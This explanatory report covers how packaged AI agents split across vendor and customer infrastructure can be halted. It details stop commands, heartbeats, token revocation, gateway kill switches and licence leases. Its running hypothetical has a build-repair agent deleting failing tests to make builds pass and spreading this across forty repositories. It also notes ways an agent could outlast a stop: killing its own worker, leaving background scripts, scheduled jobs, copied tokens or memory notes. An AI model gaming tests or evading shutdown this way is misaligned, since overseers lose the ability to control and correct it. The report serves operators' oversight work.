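# Who can shut down a vendor's AI agent running on a customer's infrastructure

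## What a packaged agent consists of and where its parts run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database to act on other computer systems. Companies can buy ready-made agents from a vendor, which trains the model and usually writes the software around it. The customer uses the agent on its own code and records, and the machines may belong to the vendor, the customer or a cloud company. To stop the agent, someone has to reach the part doing the work, and the parts often run in different buildings and are controlled by different firms.

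A bank might use an agent to repair broken builds. A build is the automatic process that turns source code into a working program and tests it. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists fixing builds among the jobs that agents now do unattended, along with testing releases and triaging alerts. Suppose a build fails at two in the morning because an outside software library has changed. The agent reads the error log, edits the file that lists the libraries, runs the tests and pushes its fix to the bank's code repository. But it got the tests to pass by deleting the ones that failed, and it is now doing the same in forty other repositories. An engineer on duty notices and needs to know who can stop the agent.

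The engineer can probably shut down the machine that runs the agent's commands. The model that chooses those commands may be in a data centre belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon, where the bank's staff cannot switch anything off. Staff at the model's maker could cut off the model, but they cannot see the bank's repositories and have no reason to suspect a problem. Another company may host the repositories. It could reject the agent's changes, but its staff probably do not know the agent exists.

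### The parts

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who can copy and run them can use the model. Inference means running the model to produce its next output. For the largest models, inference takes racks of specialised chips, so most customers buy it from a provider.

A packaged agent is a model sold together with a harness and the tools it needs. The model by itself only produces text, and the harness is the program that turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far, passes on any tool request in the reply, and includes the result in the next call to the model. In the bank, the model might output a request to run the test suite, and the next call would contain a page of error messages. One repair can take many of these rounds.

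The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, usually a container or a virtual machine. If the sandbox and the harness are on different networks, a worker process next to the sandbox connects them by fetching the agent's tasks, running its tool calls and returning the results. The control plane is the service that starts, schedules, configures and stops agents. Credentials are the keys and tokens that let the agent or its worker use other systems, and the session log records each step.

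Vendors have not always separated these parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, the sandbox and the session in a single container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string of text. The session log is stored outside both. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports a tool error to the model and can set up a new sandbox when the model tries again.

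This is good engineering for an agent that has to work for hours, but it makes killing a process a poor way to stop the agent. If the bank's engineer had killed a sandbox like this, the agent would have received an error message and perhaps a new sandbox.

In the same redesign, Anthropic moved the agent's access tokens away from the code that the model writes. When both were in a single container, an attacker who hid instructions in a file or web page (a prompt injection) only had to get the model to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions. For Git, the system that stores the bank's source code, the set-up process now uses the repository's token to copy the code and configure the connection, so the agent can push changes without handling the token. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard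 for connecting agents to outside services, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. Whoever runs the vault can in principle cut the agent off from a service by deleting that service's credential. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, points out that Anthropic promises this protection only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", so a customer has to check every other service that the agent reaches.

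The build-repair agent depends on credentials from several issuers. The model provider issues the key that inference is billed to. Whoever runs the control plane issues the key the worker uses to collect its tasks. The bank, or the company that hosts the bank's code, issues the token that lets the agent push changes.

### Three parties and four kinds of halt

The vendor is the firm that makes the agent or the model inside it. The customer is the organisation that deploys the agent on its own systems. The infrastructure operator runs the machines, and may be the vendor, the customer or a cloud company. An agent can have more than one infrastructure operator, since its inference and sandbox may run in different places.

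People who say that somebody should "shut the agent down" may mean any of four acts. Suppose that the bank runs the harness and the workers itself, buys inference from Amazon, keeps its code with an outside hosting company, and got the agent software from Anthropic. Each act then has a different natural holder:

- Stopping inference. Amazon can refuse the bank's requests, after which the model makes no more decisions. A command already under way carries on. If the agent has started a script that works through all forty repositories, the script no longer needs the model.
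- Stopping tool calls. The bank's own engineers can shut down the workers and the sandboxes. The model may go on producing requests, but nothing carries them out. The agent's tokens remain valid.
- Withdrawing credentials. The hosting company can revoke the token for the repositories. The agent can still run tests and edit files in its sandbox, and can no longer push the results.
- Withdrawing the product. Anthropic can stop supplying the software or retire a model. That prevents new installations, and may do nothing to a copy that the bank has already installed.

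The bank also has partial control over some of the other parts. It can stop inference by deleting its own key for Amazon's service, and its administrators can usually revoke a repository token without calling the hosting company. Moving one part of the agent to another building changes who holds these controls. Six arrangements cover most of the packaged agents that firms sell at the end of 2026.

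### Six arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor hosts everything. A customer of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, defines an agent by its model, instructions and tools, starts a session, and can exchange messages with the agent or interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists the service as beta on Anthropic's own platform and on the versions it offers through Amazon's and Google's clouds. OpenAI's counterpart, the Agents API, has been in public beta since 10 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the company hosts the harness, which also drives its coding agent Codex, and will host the sandbox for customers who want that.

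An agent that runs entirely on the vendor's infrastructure can still act inside the customer's network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes MCP tunnels, a feature in research preview. The customer installs a small gateway that opens one outbound connection, and the agent can then use internal databases and ticketing systems as tools. The customer could end that access by closing the gateway, but the agent would keep running at Anthropic with any other tools it had.

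Cloud companies have also begun to take over the hosting. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, in preview since 2 December. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, sells access to models through Bedrock. Anthropic supplies the harness and AWS operates the service. A similar product for OpenAI's models, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI, is in public preview, as OpenAI (2026) reported the day before. To the customer, both look much like the vendor's own hosting, but a request to stop the service would go to Amazon.

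#### The customer's sandbox, the vendor's harness

In May 2026 Anthropic began letting customers supply the sandbox, through a product called self-hosted sandboxes that is still in beta. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how it works. The customer creates an environment that acts as a work queue. When the customer's application starts a session, Anthropic places it in the queue. A worker on the customer's machines polls the queue, claims the session and downloads the instructions and memory the agent needs. Claude runs at Anthropic and requests tool calls, and the worker runs each one locally and sends back the result.

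The bank's worker fetches commands from Anthropic over an outbound web connection, so Anthropic does not need to connect to the bank's network. If the bank stops the worker, tool calls stop. A new session created while no worker is running waits in the queue until one connects, so an engineer who restarts the machines the next morning may also restart the agent's work.

Anthropic's *Security model* puts the company's security boundary at the edge of the sandbox. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox image, and the customer has to limit what the tools can access and which hosts they can contact. The worker's key allows little beyond collecting tasks from one queue and returning results. Anthropic checks the key on every request, so revoking it takes effect on the worker's next call. That takes seconds if the agent makes a call every few seconds, but longer if the worker is halfway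 through an hour-long command.

OpenAI splits its Agents API along the same line. The customer starts a program that OpenAI calls an executor inside its own environment, and the executor connects outwards to receive commands and return results. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that the executor reconnects if the connection drops, so a short network failure only pauses the agent. Code that the agent writes can read the executor's key, but the key only permits connecting an environment, and the customer can revoke it. OpenAI's *Architecture* states that a customer that brings its own environment owns "provisioning, reconnection, shutdown". Cursor, which makes a coding agent, followed the same pattern in September 2026. Customers manage the machines, and the agents "are still started and managed from Cursor", Pertschuk writes in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*.

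The customer does not have to own the machines. Anthropic and OpenAI both support sandboxes hosted by outside providers such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel. If a bank used one of these providers, the provider would be an additional infrastructure operator that could switch the sandbox off.

#### The customer's harness, a provider's model

The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* observed when the sandboxes launched that Anthropic was not handing over full control, since the agent loop stayed on its servers. That changed on 12 November 2026, when Anthropic opened a private beta of self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, available only through its account teams. In the beta, the customer runs the workers, a database for the session history, and the Managed Agents server, which contains the harness. The customer also holds the credentials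 and can keep them in its own secrets manager. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, based on the product's documentation, that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

The model runs outside the customer's infrastructure. Each request goes to a provider that the customer picks: Anthropic directly, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. The customer can also route requests through its own gateway first. Choosing the provider also means choosing who can stop inference. A bank that sends its requests through Microsoft, for example, depends on Microsoft to keep answering them. If the bank has its own gateway, its staff can also block every request there at once.

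Vonk (2026), who read the documentation but has not run the product, reports in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that every tool result still goes to the model provider, including file contents and command output. If the provider is Anthropic, each request also carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. The customer cannot turn these off, and Anthropic can use them to attribute usage to a particular agent. The server does not send them to other providers.

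Vonk and Cornelißen both mention a default setting that means the model's own safeguards may not stop a misbehaving agent. If the provider is Anthropic and a safety filter declines a request, another Claude model, possibly a weaker one, may answer instead, and the agent keeps running. A customer that wants the refusal to stand has to switch the fallback off.

A customer that runs the harness has to secure the server and the database, install updates, and watch for unusual activity, all of which Anthropic used to do. Cornelißen notes that the agent's command line is a real shell with all the worker's permissions, so only the surrounding container or virtual machine confines it. For the bank's night engineer, this arrangement is still a large improvement on the ones above, because the bank's own staff administer the server that runs the agent, the workers that carry out its commands, and the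 tokens it uses.

#### A cloud company's machines in the customer's building

AWS AI Factories move inference itself onto the customer's site. Claude became available there on 2 December 2026. The next day, Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's models as "becoming available" in the same way. Amazon says the customer provides the space and power, while AWS deploys and operates the machines, including the AI chips, network and storage. The customer uses the models through the same Bedrock interface as in an ordinary AWS data centre. Prompts and answers stay on hardware in the customer's building, under a design Amazon calls zero operator access, which means AWS staff have no technical means to read what the machines process.

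Press reports have blurred who supplies what. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, says the customer provides the "physical data center hardware" and that the Turkish bank Akbank already uses Claude this way, but Amazon lists Akbank among organisations "looking to" do so. Who supplies the hardware matters because a customer that owned and ran the servers could shut down a single model at will. A customer that supplies only a room and electricity has to rely on its service contract with the operator or cut the power to all the servers.

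Cutting the power would stop inference, but it would also stop everything else in the AI Factory. The bank may not be the only user, because Amazon lets a customer share the capacity with a "trusted community", such as the agencies in a national government programme.

An AI Factory determines where inference takes place, but not where the rest of the agent runs. According to Wheatley, the supported applications at launch include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose harness can run on a developer's own computer. In that case, the bank would control the harness and the sandbox, while AWS would control the model a few metres away. The available models are Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions.

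#### Air-gapped systems

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so every part the agent needs must already be inside. Google sells an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, its package of hardware and software for customers' own sites, and began offering its Gemini models on it in 2025. Microsoft has put OpenAI's models into the isolated cloud it runs for top-secret US government work. Claude has run on classified US military networks, which led to a dispute over whether Anthropic could disable it there.

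The vendor cannot send a stop command remotely across an air gap. Somebody has to carry it in or telephone a person who is already inside. The machines may be run by the customer's own staff, a contractor, or cloud company employees with the right security clearance, so an air gap does not by itself put the customer in charge.

An air-gapped network can also remove other people's means of halting the agent. If the bank's build-repair agent worked in one, its code repository would be in there too, and the outside hosting company could no longer halt the agent by revoking a token.

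#### Weights in the customer's hands

Finally, the customer may hold a copy of the weights and run the model on machines of its choosing. Some vendors, including Mistral and Cohere, license their weights commercially, and the contract sets the conditions of use. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, as Amazon did with Ergo in December 2026 (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*).

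Harnesses are available on similar terms. OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex harness, even though it runs that harness itself for users of the Agents API. A bank with enough chips could combine a downloaded model with an open-source harness and own every part of its build-repair agent. No firm would then be selling it a packaged agent. The model's maker could publish a warning or a better version, but the bank's copy would run as before. Under a commercial licence, the vendor could at least make a legal demand that the bank stop, but the servers would still belong to the bank.

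If the bank rents its machines from a cloud company, that company can still turn them off. A customer that holds the weights can start the model again somewhere else.

The table shows who runs or holds each part. Where the outcome depends on the customer's choices, it gives the usual possibilities.

| Arrangement | Weights and inference | Harness and control plane | Sandbox and worker | Credentials for the customer's systems | Session log | Examples and status, December 2026 |
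|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Mostly the vendor's vault | Vendor | Claude Managed Agents (beta); OpenAI Agents API with OpenAI's sandbox (public beta) |
| Customer's sandbox, vendor's harness | Vendor | Vendor | Customer or a sandbox provider | Vendor's vault, plus anything the customer puts in the sandbox | Vendor; some content also passes through the customer's worker | Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes (beta); OpenAI Agents API with the customer's sandbox (public beta) |
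| Customer's harness, provider's model | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents (private beta) |
| Cloud company's machines in the customer's building | Cloud company, on the customer's site | Depends on the harness; customer for a locally run coding agent | Depends on the harness | Depends on the harness | Depends on the harness | AWS AI Factories with Claude (available) and OpenAI models (becoming available) |
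| Air-gapped | Whoever runs the closed network | Same | Same | Same | Same | Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud (offered since 2025); classified government networks |
| Weights held by the customer | Customer, on its own or rented machines | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Ergo (open weights); commercially licensed models |

### "On premises" and "self-hosted"

In sales material, "self-hosted" can describe several different arrangements. Two Anthropic products have the term in their names, but Anthropic runs the harness in one and the customer runs it in the other. OpenAI uses the term for a sandbox whose harness runs at OpenAI. It is also the usual term for running a downloaded model, where the customer hosts everything. A "self-hosted" sandbox may also run on a third party's servers, such as those of Modal or Cloudflare.

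"On premises" is also inexact. Anthropic uses it for a harness that runs in the customer's data centre but sends every request to a model elsewhere. Amazon uses it for a model that runs in the customer's data centre on machines that Amazon operates. The term also fits an air-gapped system, or an open-weight model on the bank's own servers. Vonk concludes that "self-hosting" means something only once a customer knows what it is hosting. The bank's night engineer would need to know specifically which machine the harness is on, who can log in to it, whose key the worker uses, and which company answers the model requests.

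## How a running agent is stopped

Suppose Anthropic runs the harness, the bank runs the sandbox, and the engineer on duty decides to stop the build-repair agent. Anthropic has published the interface between the two sides and the code of its worker, so a reader can trace a stop command from the engineer to the process editing the files. The stop command only changes a record on Anthropic's servers. The agent's commands keep running in the bank's sandbox until the bank's worker reads that record and acts on it.

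### The work queue

Anthropic's *Work*, the reference for the queue's interface, lists five states for a session's item in the queue: queued, starting, active, stopping and stopped. New sessions enter the queue, as do long-dormant sessions when someone sends them a message.

Each time the worker polls the queue, the request can wait up to 999 milliseconds for an item. When the worker receives an item, it sends an acknowledgement, which removes the item from the queue and moves it to "starting". By default, another worker can claim the item if no acknowledgement arrives within five seconds.

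From then on the worker holds a lease, a time-limited permission to work on the session. It renews the lease by sending a regular signal called a heartbeat. The lease keeps two workers from running the same session if one loses its connection. Anthropic's server rejects any heartbeat that doesn't repeat the timestamp of the one before. The Python version of the worker, as Anthropic published it in May 2026, sends a heartbeat about every 30 seconds, or more often if the lease is short. It uses a lease length of 90 seconds until the server replies with the actual length.

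Each reply also contains the item's current state, which is how a stop reaches the sandbox. Because the worker makes all the connections, the stop can't arrive until the worker's next heartbeat.

### Graceful and forced stops

To stop a session, the engineer sends a request that names the work item. When the request is for a graceful stop, according to Anthropic, the worker finishes its current tool call, posts a final status and releases the session. A forced stop interrupts the tool call.

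Anthropic tells customers to send the request with their organisation's API key, and to keep that key off the worker's machine, where the agent's commands could read it. So an engineer who can log in to the sandbox machines but doesn't have that key may be unable to send the request. The engineer also needs the identifier of the right work item. In June 2026, the call that lists work items was not available on the version of Anthropic's platform offered through AWS.

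The worker's code shows that the worker, not Anthropic, stops the processes in the sandbox, even in a forced stop, which the reference describes as stopping work "immediately". After either kind of stop, the next heartbeat returns "stopping" or "stopped". The worker then cancels the session's tool calls, shuts down the shell in which it runs the agent's commands, and deletes the instruction files it downloaded for the session. If the worker has crashed or hung, Anthropic has no other way to reach those processes.

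The worker itself also sends a forced stop at the end of every session, after shutting down its tools, so that the lease does not sit unused until it expires. Nothing is left to kill at that point, so the request can only be closing the record. Anthropic's TypeScript version also sends this stop.

*Stop work item*, from another vendor, Qoder, describes an almost identical interface and documents its state changes more fully. A graceful stop moves an active item to "stopping", and the worker has to call again to confirm that it has finished. A forced stop moves the item straight to "stopped", with no confirmation from the worker. If Anthropic's server behaves the same way, the bank's engineer could force a stop and see "stopped" while a script continued deleting tests for another half a minute. The engineer would have to look inside the sandbox to confirm that the script had ended.

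A graceful stop may also be more abrupt than described. The May 2026 Python worker responds to both "stopping" and "stopped" by cancelling the session's tool run. A customer relying on a graceful stop to let a database update finish should first test it on something unimportant.

If the network fails, no stop command can get through. Bigelow, writing for TechTarget, recommends that an agent lock itself or limit what it does when it loses its control connection. Similarly, Anthropic's worker treats the session as lost and shuts down the tools if no heartbeat has succeeded for the length of the lease. With a 90-second lease, that takes between one and a half and two minutes, depending on whether the network refuses connections or silently drops them. Bigelow also warns that polling is slower than pushing a message out, and wants stop commands to take effect within fractions of a second, which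 is far faster than a 30-second heartbeat allows.

These protections are part of Anthropic's prebuilt workers, which customers can replace with their own. Anthropic notes that customers who use the service through Google Cloud have to write their own workers. A custom worker that doesn't act on the state in the heartbeat reply would keep running its current command. In the simplest setup, the agent's commands also run with the same permissions as the worker, so a command could in principle kill or alter the worker that is supposed to stop it.

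### Interrupting the session

The engineer could also interrupt the session, which affects the model and the harness before the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the request returns as soon as Anthropic has queued the interrupt, so the agent may still be running after a successful reply. The interrupt ends a model response immediately but can take longer if tool calls are running. The session then becomes idle and gives the same reason as a session that completed its task, so a monitoring tool that reads only the final status cannot distinguish an interrupted session from a completed one.

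According to Anthropic, an interrupt in a session with several agents reaches all of them unless the sender names one. Anthropic's *Reference* states that the interrupt does not end workflow runs, which are multi-phase jobs that an agent can start and that use their own threads. An open workflow run can keep the session going after the interrupt, and the customer then has to deal with the run separately.

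An interrupt is easy to undo, sometimes by accident, because the session keeps its history and the next message starts the agent working again. Suppose the bank's build system messages the agent whenever a build fails. If the engineer interrupts the agent and another build fails five minutes later, the agent goes back to work. Stopping the work item has a similar weakness, since a message to a dormant session puts a new item in the queue. To end a session for good, the engineer should archive or delete it and turn off whatever sends the messages.

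A spending limit is harder to undo by accident. Once a session reaches its budget, messages can't resume it unless somebody raises or removes the budget. If the bank set each repair's budget a little above the usual cost, a runaway agent would stop when it reached that limit, even if everybody was asleep.

Ending the vendor's session may leave the customer's machines running. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, deleting a session in the Agents API does not stop its environment. The customer has to stop the machines separately, and OpenAI sends no automatic notice that could trigger this when a session is deleted.

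A stop button in a chat program can mislead in the same way. Slack's *agent_session_stopped* explains that when a user clicks stop, Slack halts any message the agent is streaming and notifies the agent's application. The application then has to stop the work. If its developers never wrote code for that, the text on the screen would freeze while the agent kept working.

### Killing the worker or the container

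The bank owns the machines that run the agent's commands, so the engineer can also stop those commands without Anthropic. The usual first step on a Linux machine is to send a termination signal, which is a request for a program to close. When Anthropic's command-line worker receives this signal, it lets the running tool calls finish before it exits. If the current tool call is a script that works through forty repositories, the script would finish all forty.

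The engineer can instead send a kill signal, which the worker cannot delay. But the worker then cannot clean up. It does not shut down its shell, so programs the shell started may keep running. Anthropic warns that copies of the agent's memory files, which the worker deletes at the end of a normal session, stay on the disk.

If the bank runs several workers, killing one may only move the job to another, because the dead worker stops sending heartbeats, its lease expires, and a second worker can claim the session. The engineer has to stop all the workers on that queue, or stop the session first.

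Containers make it much simpler to stop an agent. Anthropic documents a set-up in which a small program polls the queue and starts a fresh container for each session. If the engineer kills the container, every process in it stops, including anything the agent left running in the background. The engineer can do this from the host machine, which the agent's commands can't reach.

Anthropic gives similar advice for Claude Code's self-hosted environments, a public beta feature that runs the coding agent's program on the customer's machines while the model stays at Anthropic. A program called a runner starts each session. Anthropic recommends putting every runner in a fresh container or virtual machine that disappears when the runner exits.

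Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments reference* lists the runner's timings. When a session ends, the runner gives the Claude process five seconds to exit and then kills it. When the runner receives a shutdown signal, by default it does not wait for the agent's current turn to finish. To keep routine restarts from ruining long jobs, customers can make the runner wait up to 24 hours for running work, or keep serving its sessions for up to seven days after the first signal. If an engineer sent the ordinary shutdown signal to such a runner in an emergency, it could keep running for hours or days.

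The runner can also limit how long a session lasts, but the limit is off by default. In recent versions, a session that reaches the limit can resume when the user sends another message. The runner terminates the session only if it still exists after a grace period.

The customer's own automation can replace a sandbox that an engineer has killed. OpenAI's customers can set up a program that starts a sandbox whenever a session needs one. A command that was running in the old sandbox does not restart by itself, but the next input to the session can trigger a request for a new connection, and the program will then supply a machine. *Claude Managed Agents*, from the sandbox hosting company E2B, tells customers the right order for cleaning up, which is to remove the automatic notifications, then kill the sandbox that assigns the work, then kill any remaining worker sandboxes.

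### Revoking keys and tokens

If the bank revokes its worker's key, the worker's next call fails. The prebuilt worker sends a heartbeat call about every 30 seconds, even during an hour-long command. The Python version treats a rejected heartbeat as a permanent failure and shuts down its tools. So revoking the key should halt the sandbox in about half a minute, which is about as fast as a stop command. It also halts every other session on that queue, and the workers stay idle until somebody gives them a new key.

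Newer work items can carry their own secret, which the worker uses for that session in place of the shared key. Anthropic promises that revoking the shared key takes effect on the next call, but makes no such promise about the session's secret, so the bank would need to test it. On AWS and Google Cloud, the worker uses the cloud platform's credentials, which the bank has to revoke on that platform.

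None of this affects the token that lets the agent push code to the bank's repositories. Whoever issued that token has to cancel it, which can be slow because many access tokens are signed and contain their own expiry time. The service that receives such a token verifies the signature and expiry time, often without checking with the issuer whether the token is still valid. Disabling the agent's account prevents it from getting new tokens, but the one it already has works until it expires.

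Microsoft Entra, an identity service many companies use to manage logins, issues access tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Its continuous access evaluation feature notifies participating services when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. Those services can then reject the token before it expires, often almost at once, though Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Because these tokens can be rejected early, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours for people's accounts. The feature covers fewer services for software identities, such as an agent's, than for people, so the bank should check whether it covers the services its agent uses before relying on it.

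In AWS, a program usually gets temporary credentials by taking on a role, which is a named set of permissions. The credentials last an hour by default, and administrators can set anything from 15 minutes to 12 hours. AWS has no way to recall an individual set of credentials, but an administrator can attach a rule to the role that denies every request made with credentials issued before a given time. If other programs use the same role, their existing credentials stop working too.

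The vendor's own tokens have similar lifetimes. In a self-hosted Claude Code environment, the session's inference token lasts about 30 minutes, and the runner replaces it before it expires. Anthropic's *Customize sessions in self-hosted environments* warns that a leaked token stays usable for roughly that long, and that customers should not rely on their list of approved network addresses to prevent it.

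The same page describes a scripting mistake that breaks the stop channel. Customers can write a script that prepares each session and then starts Claude. The runner sends new tokens and end-of-session signals to Claude through standard input, but the script cuts that connection if it starts Claude in the background with a single "&". The session looks healthy for half an hour, and then every request fails because the first token has expired and no replacement has arrived. An end-of-session signal sent through standard input during that half hour would not arrive either.

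### Blocking the network

The bank can use a firewall rule to stop an agent without anyone's key. If it blocks the worker's connection to Anthropic, no new tool calls arrive, and the worker shuts down its tools within about two minutes. If it blocks the connection to the code repositories, the agent can continue working but cannot push anything. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the engineer may also have to close the existing ones.

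Blocking is easiest if the bank has prepared for it. Without outbound restrictions, the agent's commands can contact any outside server. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* describes a template that gives each session its own sandbox and routes its outbound traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that passes on the requests. The customer can use the proxy to restrict which sites the agent can reach. The proxy can also add credentials to the requests, as Anthropic's proxy for MCP tools does. If the bank closed such a proxy, the agent would lose its access at once and have no copy of the credentials to use elsewhere.

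### Blocking one agent at a model gateway

Some companies send all their inference requests through their own gateway. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has built a stop control into its gateway. Its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies that administrators apply to each model proxy, the point through which agents reach a model. The first flags suspicious behaviour for a person to review. The second, Agent Kill Switch, blocks an agent that the reviewer has decided to quarantine.

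The gateway reads an agent's identity from a signed token and blocks the agent if that identity exactly matches an entry on a blocklist. Other agents can keep using the same model. An administrator can lift the block in seconds, which should make people less reluctant to block an agent when they are unsure. The system logs each action and who took it.

The feature works only on gateways that the customer manages. It protects only model proxies with the policy applied, so an agent with another route to a model can bypass it. It blocks only inference, so somebody would still have to kill any script the agent had already started, or revoke its token.

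MuleSoft requires customers to register every agent under its own identity, which many companies would find the hard part. Developers often put one key for a model provider in a shared configuration file and use it for all their agents. Suppose forty of the bank's agents share a key for Amazon Bedrock. Whoever checks the key can't tell from it which agent is calling. Revoking it would stop the build-repair agent, but also the agents that screen payments for fraud and answer customers' emails. A manager might reasonably hesitate to do that when the build-repair agent has only deleted some tests.

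A gateway does not solve this problem if the agents also share an identity there. The bank has to give each agent a separate key or identity before an incident, because reissuing forty keys during one would take too long. Anthropic similarly recommends that a customer running untrusted code consider a separate workspace and environment for each group of users or programs it wants to keep apart, so that each key opens only one work queue.

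### Time to halt

The time to halt is the time from an agent's first harmful action to its last. It consists of the time it takes for people or software to detect the problem, for someone to decide what to do, for the command to arrive, and for actions already under way to finish. The methods above differ mainly in the last two.

Delay matters more for agents than for people because agents work quickly and don't take breaks. Suppose the build-repair agent takes 15 actions a minute. If the worker notices a stop command after 20 seconds, the agent has time for five more actions. If the engineer instead disables the agent's account but its token stays valid for 60 minutes, the agent has time for 900.

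The number of further actions is the rate multiplied by the delay. The table uses the same illustrative rate with delays from the systems described above. The figures are upper limits, calculated on the assumption that something can still act, whether that is the agent itself, a script it started, or another program with its token.

| What causes the delay | Delay | Further actions at 15 a minute |
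|---|---|---|
| Worker notices a stop command | 20 seconds | 5 |
| Stop command just misses a heartbeat | 30 seconds | 7 |
| Worker loses its connection and assumes the lease has lapsed | 2 minutes | 30 |
| Microsoft Entra's early revocation at its slowest | 15 minutes | 225 |
| Leaked inference token for Claude Code | 30 minutes | 450 |
| Ordinary one-hour token | 60 minutes | 900 |
| AWS role credentials at the longest setting | 12 hours | 10,800 |

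The engineer should kill the agent's container first and revoke its token immediately afterwards. Killing the container stops the agent within seconds, but anyone with a copy of the token can still use it. Revoking the token also disables the copies, but this may take most of an hour to take effect, and an agent that is still running could use the token until then.

A graceful stop waits for the agent's current command to finish, which can add a delay that the table does not show. If the agent has just started a command that takes an hour, the delay is an hour. All these delays start only when somebody sends the stop command. If the engineer takes ten minutes to notice the deleted tests, the agent has taken 150 actions by then.

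### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping the agent does not necessarily stop the programs it has started. A shell can launch a program that launches another, and killing the first may leave the others running. Molecule AI, a small developer of agent software, wrote a fix for this problem in its "Stop All" command. *fix(executor): propagate Stop All signal to in-flight tool subprocesses* describes new code that kills the whole group of processes belonging to a tool call. The code first signals the processes to close, then forcibly ends any that keep running. Molecule AI tested it on a program written to ignore the first signal. The fix is off by default, so an operator has to turn it on before "Stop All" reaches those processes.

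Scheduled jobs are harder to find. If the agent scheduled a job inside its container, the job disappears with the container. But a build-repair agent can also edit the files that set what the code host runs and when. If it added a nightly task that reruns its repair script, the code host would start that task every night, on its own machines and with its own credentials, even after the agent was killed.

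The agent may have copied credentials, since its commands can read files and settings in the sandbox. A token could end up in a log, in a commit, or, if the agent followed an attacker's hidden instructions, on an outside server. The bank would need to revoke every credential the agent could have read, even those it had no reason to use.

The agent's memory can also remain after it is stopped. Self-hosted sandboxes can use memory stores, hosted by Anthropic, that carry notes from one session to the next. The worker copies the agent's changes back to the store. If the agent noted that deleting a failing test is a quick way to repair a build, another session could read that note the next day and do the same. The bank should check the store before it lets the agent work again. Anthropic keeps the version history, which should help.

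Stopping the agent does not undo the changes it has already made. The bank can restore the deleted tests from Git's history, but builds that passed without those tests may already have put faulty code into use. Someone has to check all forty repositories to find out what was released that night.

### Which agents have a documented stop control

Anthropic's documentation is unusually detailed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents and found no documented way to stop some that act autonomously, including Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automations that customers build with n8n. On some business platforms, the only documented choices were to stop all the agents or withdraw the deployment, which is the same problem that a shared key creates.

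The index covers what companies had published by the end of 2025. A missing document does not prove that the control is missing, and some of these vendors may have added one since. But a stop control is of little use to an engineer who cannot find the instructions in an emergency.

Documentation also doesn't guarantee how an agent will stop, as the difference between Anthropic's description of a graceful stop and its worker's code suggests. Bigelow recommends regular shutdown drills that measure the response time and check that the credentials stop working. The bank could run one in an afternoon. An engineer would have the agent start a harmless script that writes the time to a file every second and launches a second copy of itself in the background. After sending a forced stop, the engineer would check when each copy wrote its last line and then try to push a change with the agent's token.

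## How licences and connections let a vendor switch a product off

The bank's engineer can kill a container on the bank's own machines, but the vendor's staff usually have no way to reach it. To be able to switch its product off, the vendor has to design it in advance to need something from the vendor every so often, such as a new licence or a reply from a server. The vendor can then switch the product off by withholding the licence or reply. Software firms have long used this method to make customers pay. A firm chasing an unpaid bill can wait a month, so many of these switches are far too slow to stop an agent that is deleting tests.

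### Licence checks, leases and grace periods

In an online licence check, the product contacts the vendor's server when it starts or at regular intervals, and the server reports whether the licence is valid. The vendor can change the reply at any time, and the change takes effect at the next check. The programmers also have to decide what the product does if no reply comes. If it keeps running, a customer can defeat the check with a firewall rule, but if it stops, a failure at the vendor can stop every customer's copy.

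A signed licence file works without a connection. The vendor writes a small file containing the customer's name, the product and an expiry date, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. The product holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. When the product starts, it verifies the signature and compares the expiry date with the machine's clock. If the bank edited the date, the signature would no longer match. But the vendor can't recall the file, so a one-year licence on the bank's server remains valid for the year even if the vendor changes its mind the next day. The bank could try to extend the licence by turning back the clock, so some products record the latest time the clock has shown and refuse to run if it shows an earlier one.

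Vendors can also issue short licences and renew them automatically over the network. Each renewal then acts as a lease, like the one Anthropic's worker holds on a session, and the vendor ends it by not renewing the licence. A shorter lease lets the vendor switch the product off sooner, but it makes the customer more dependent on the connection.

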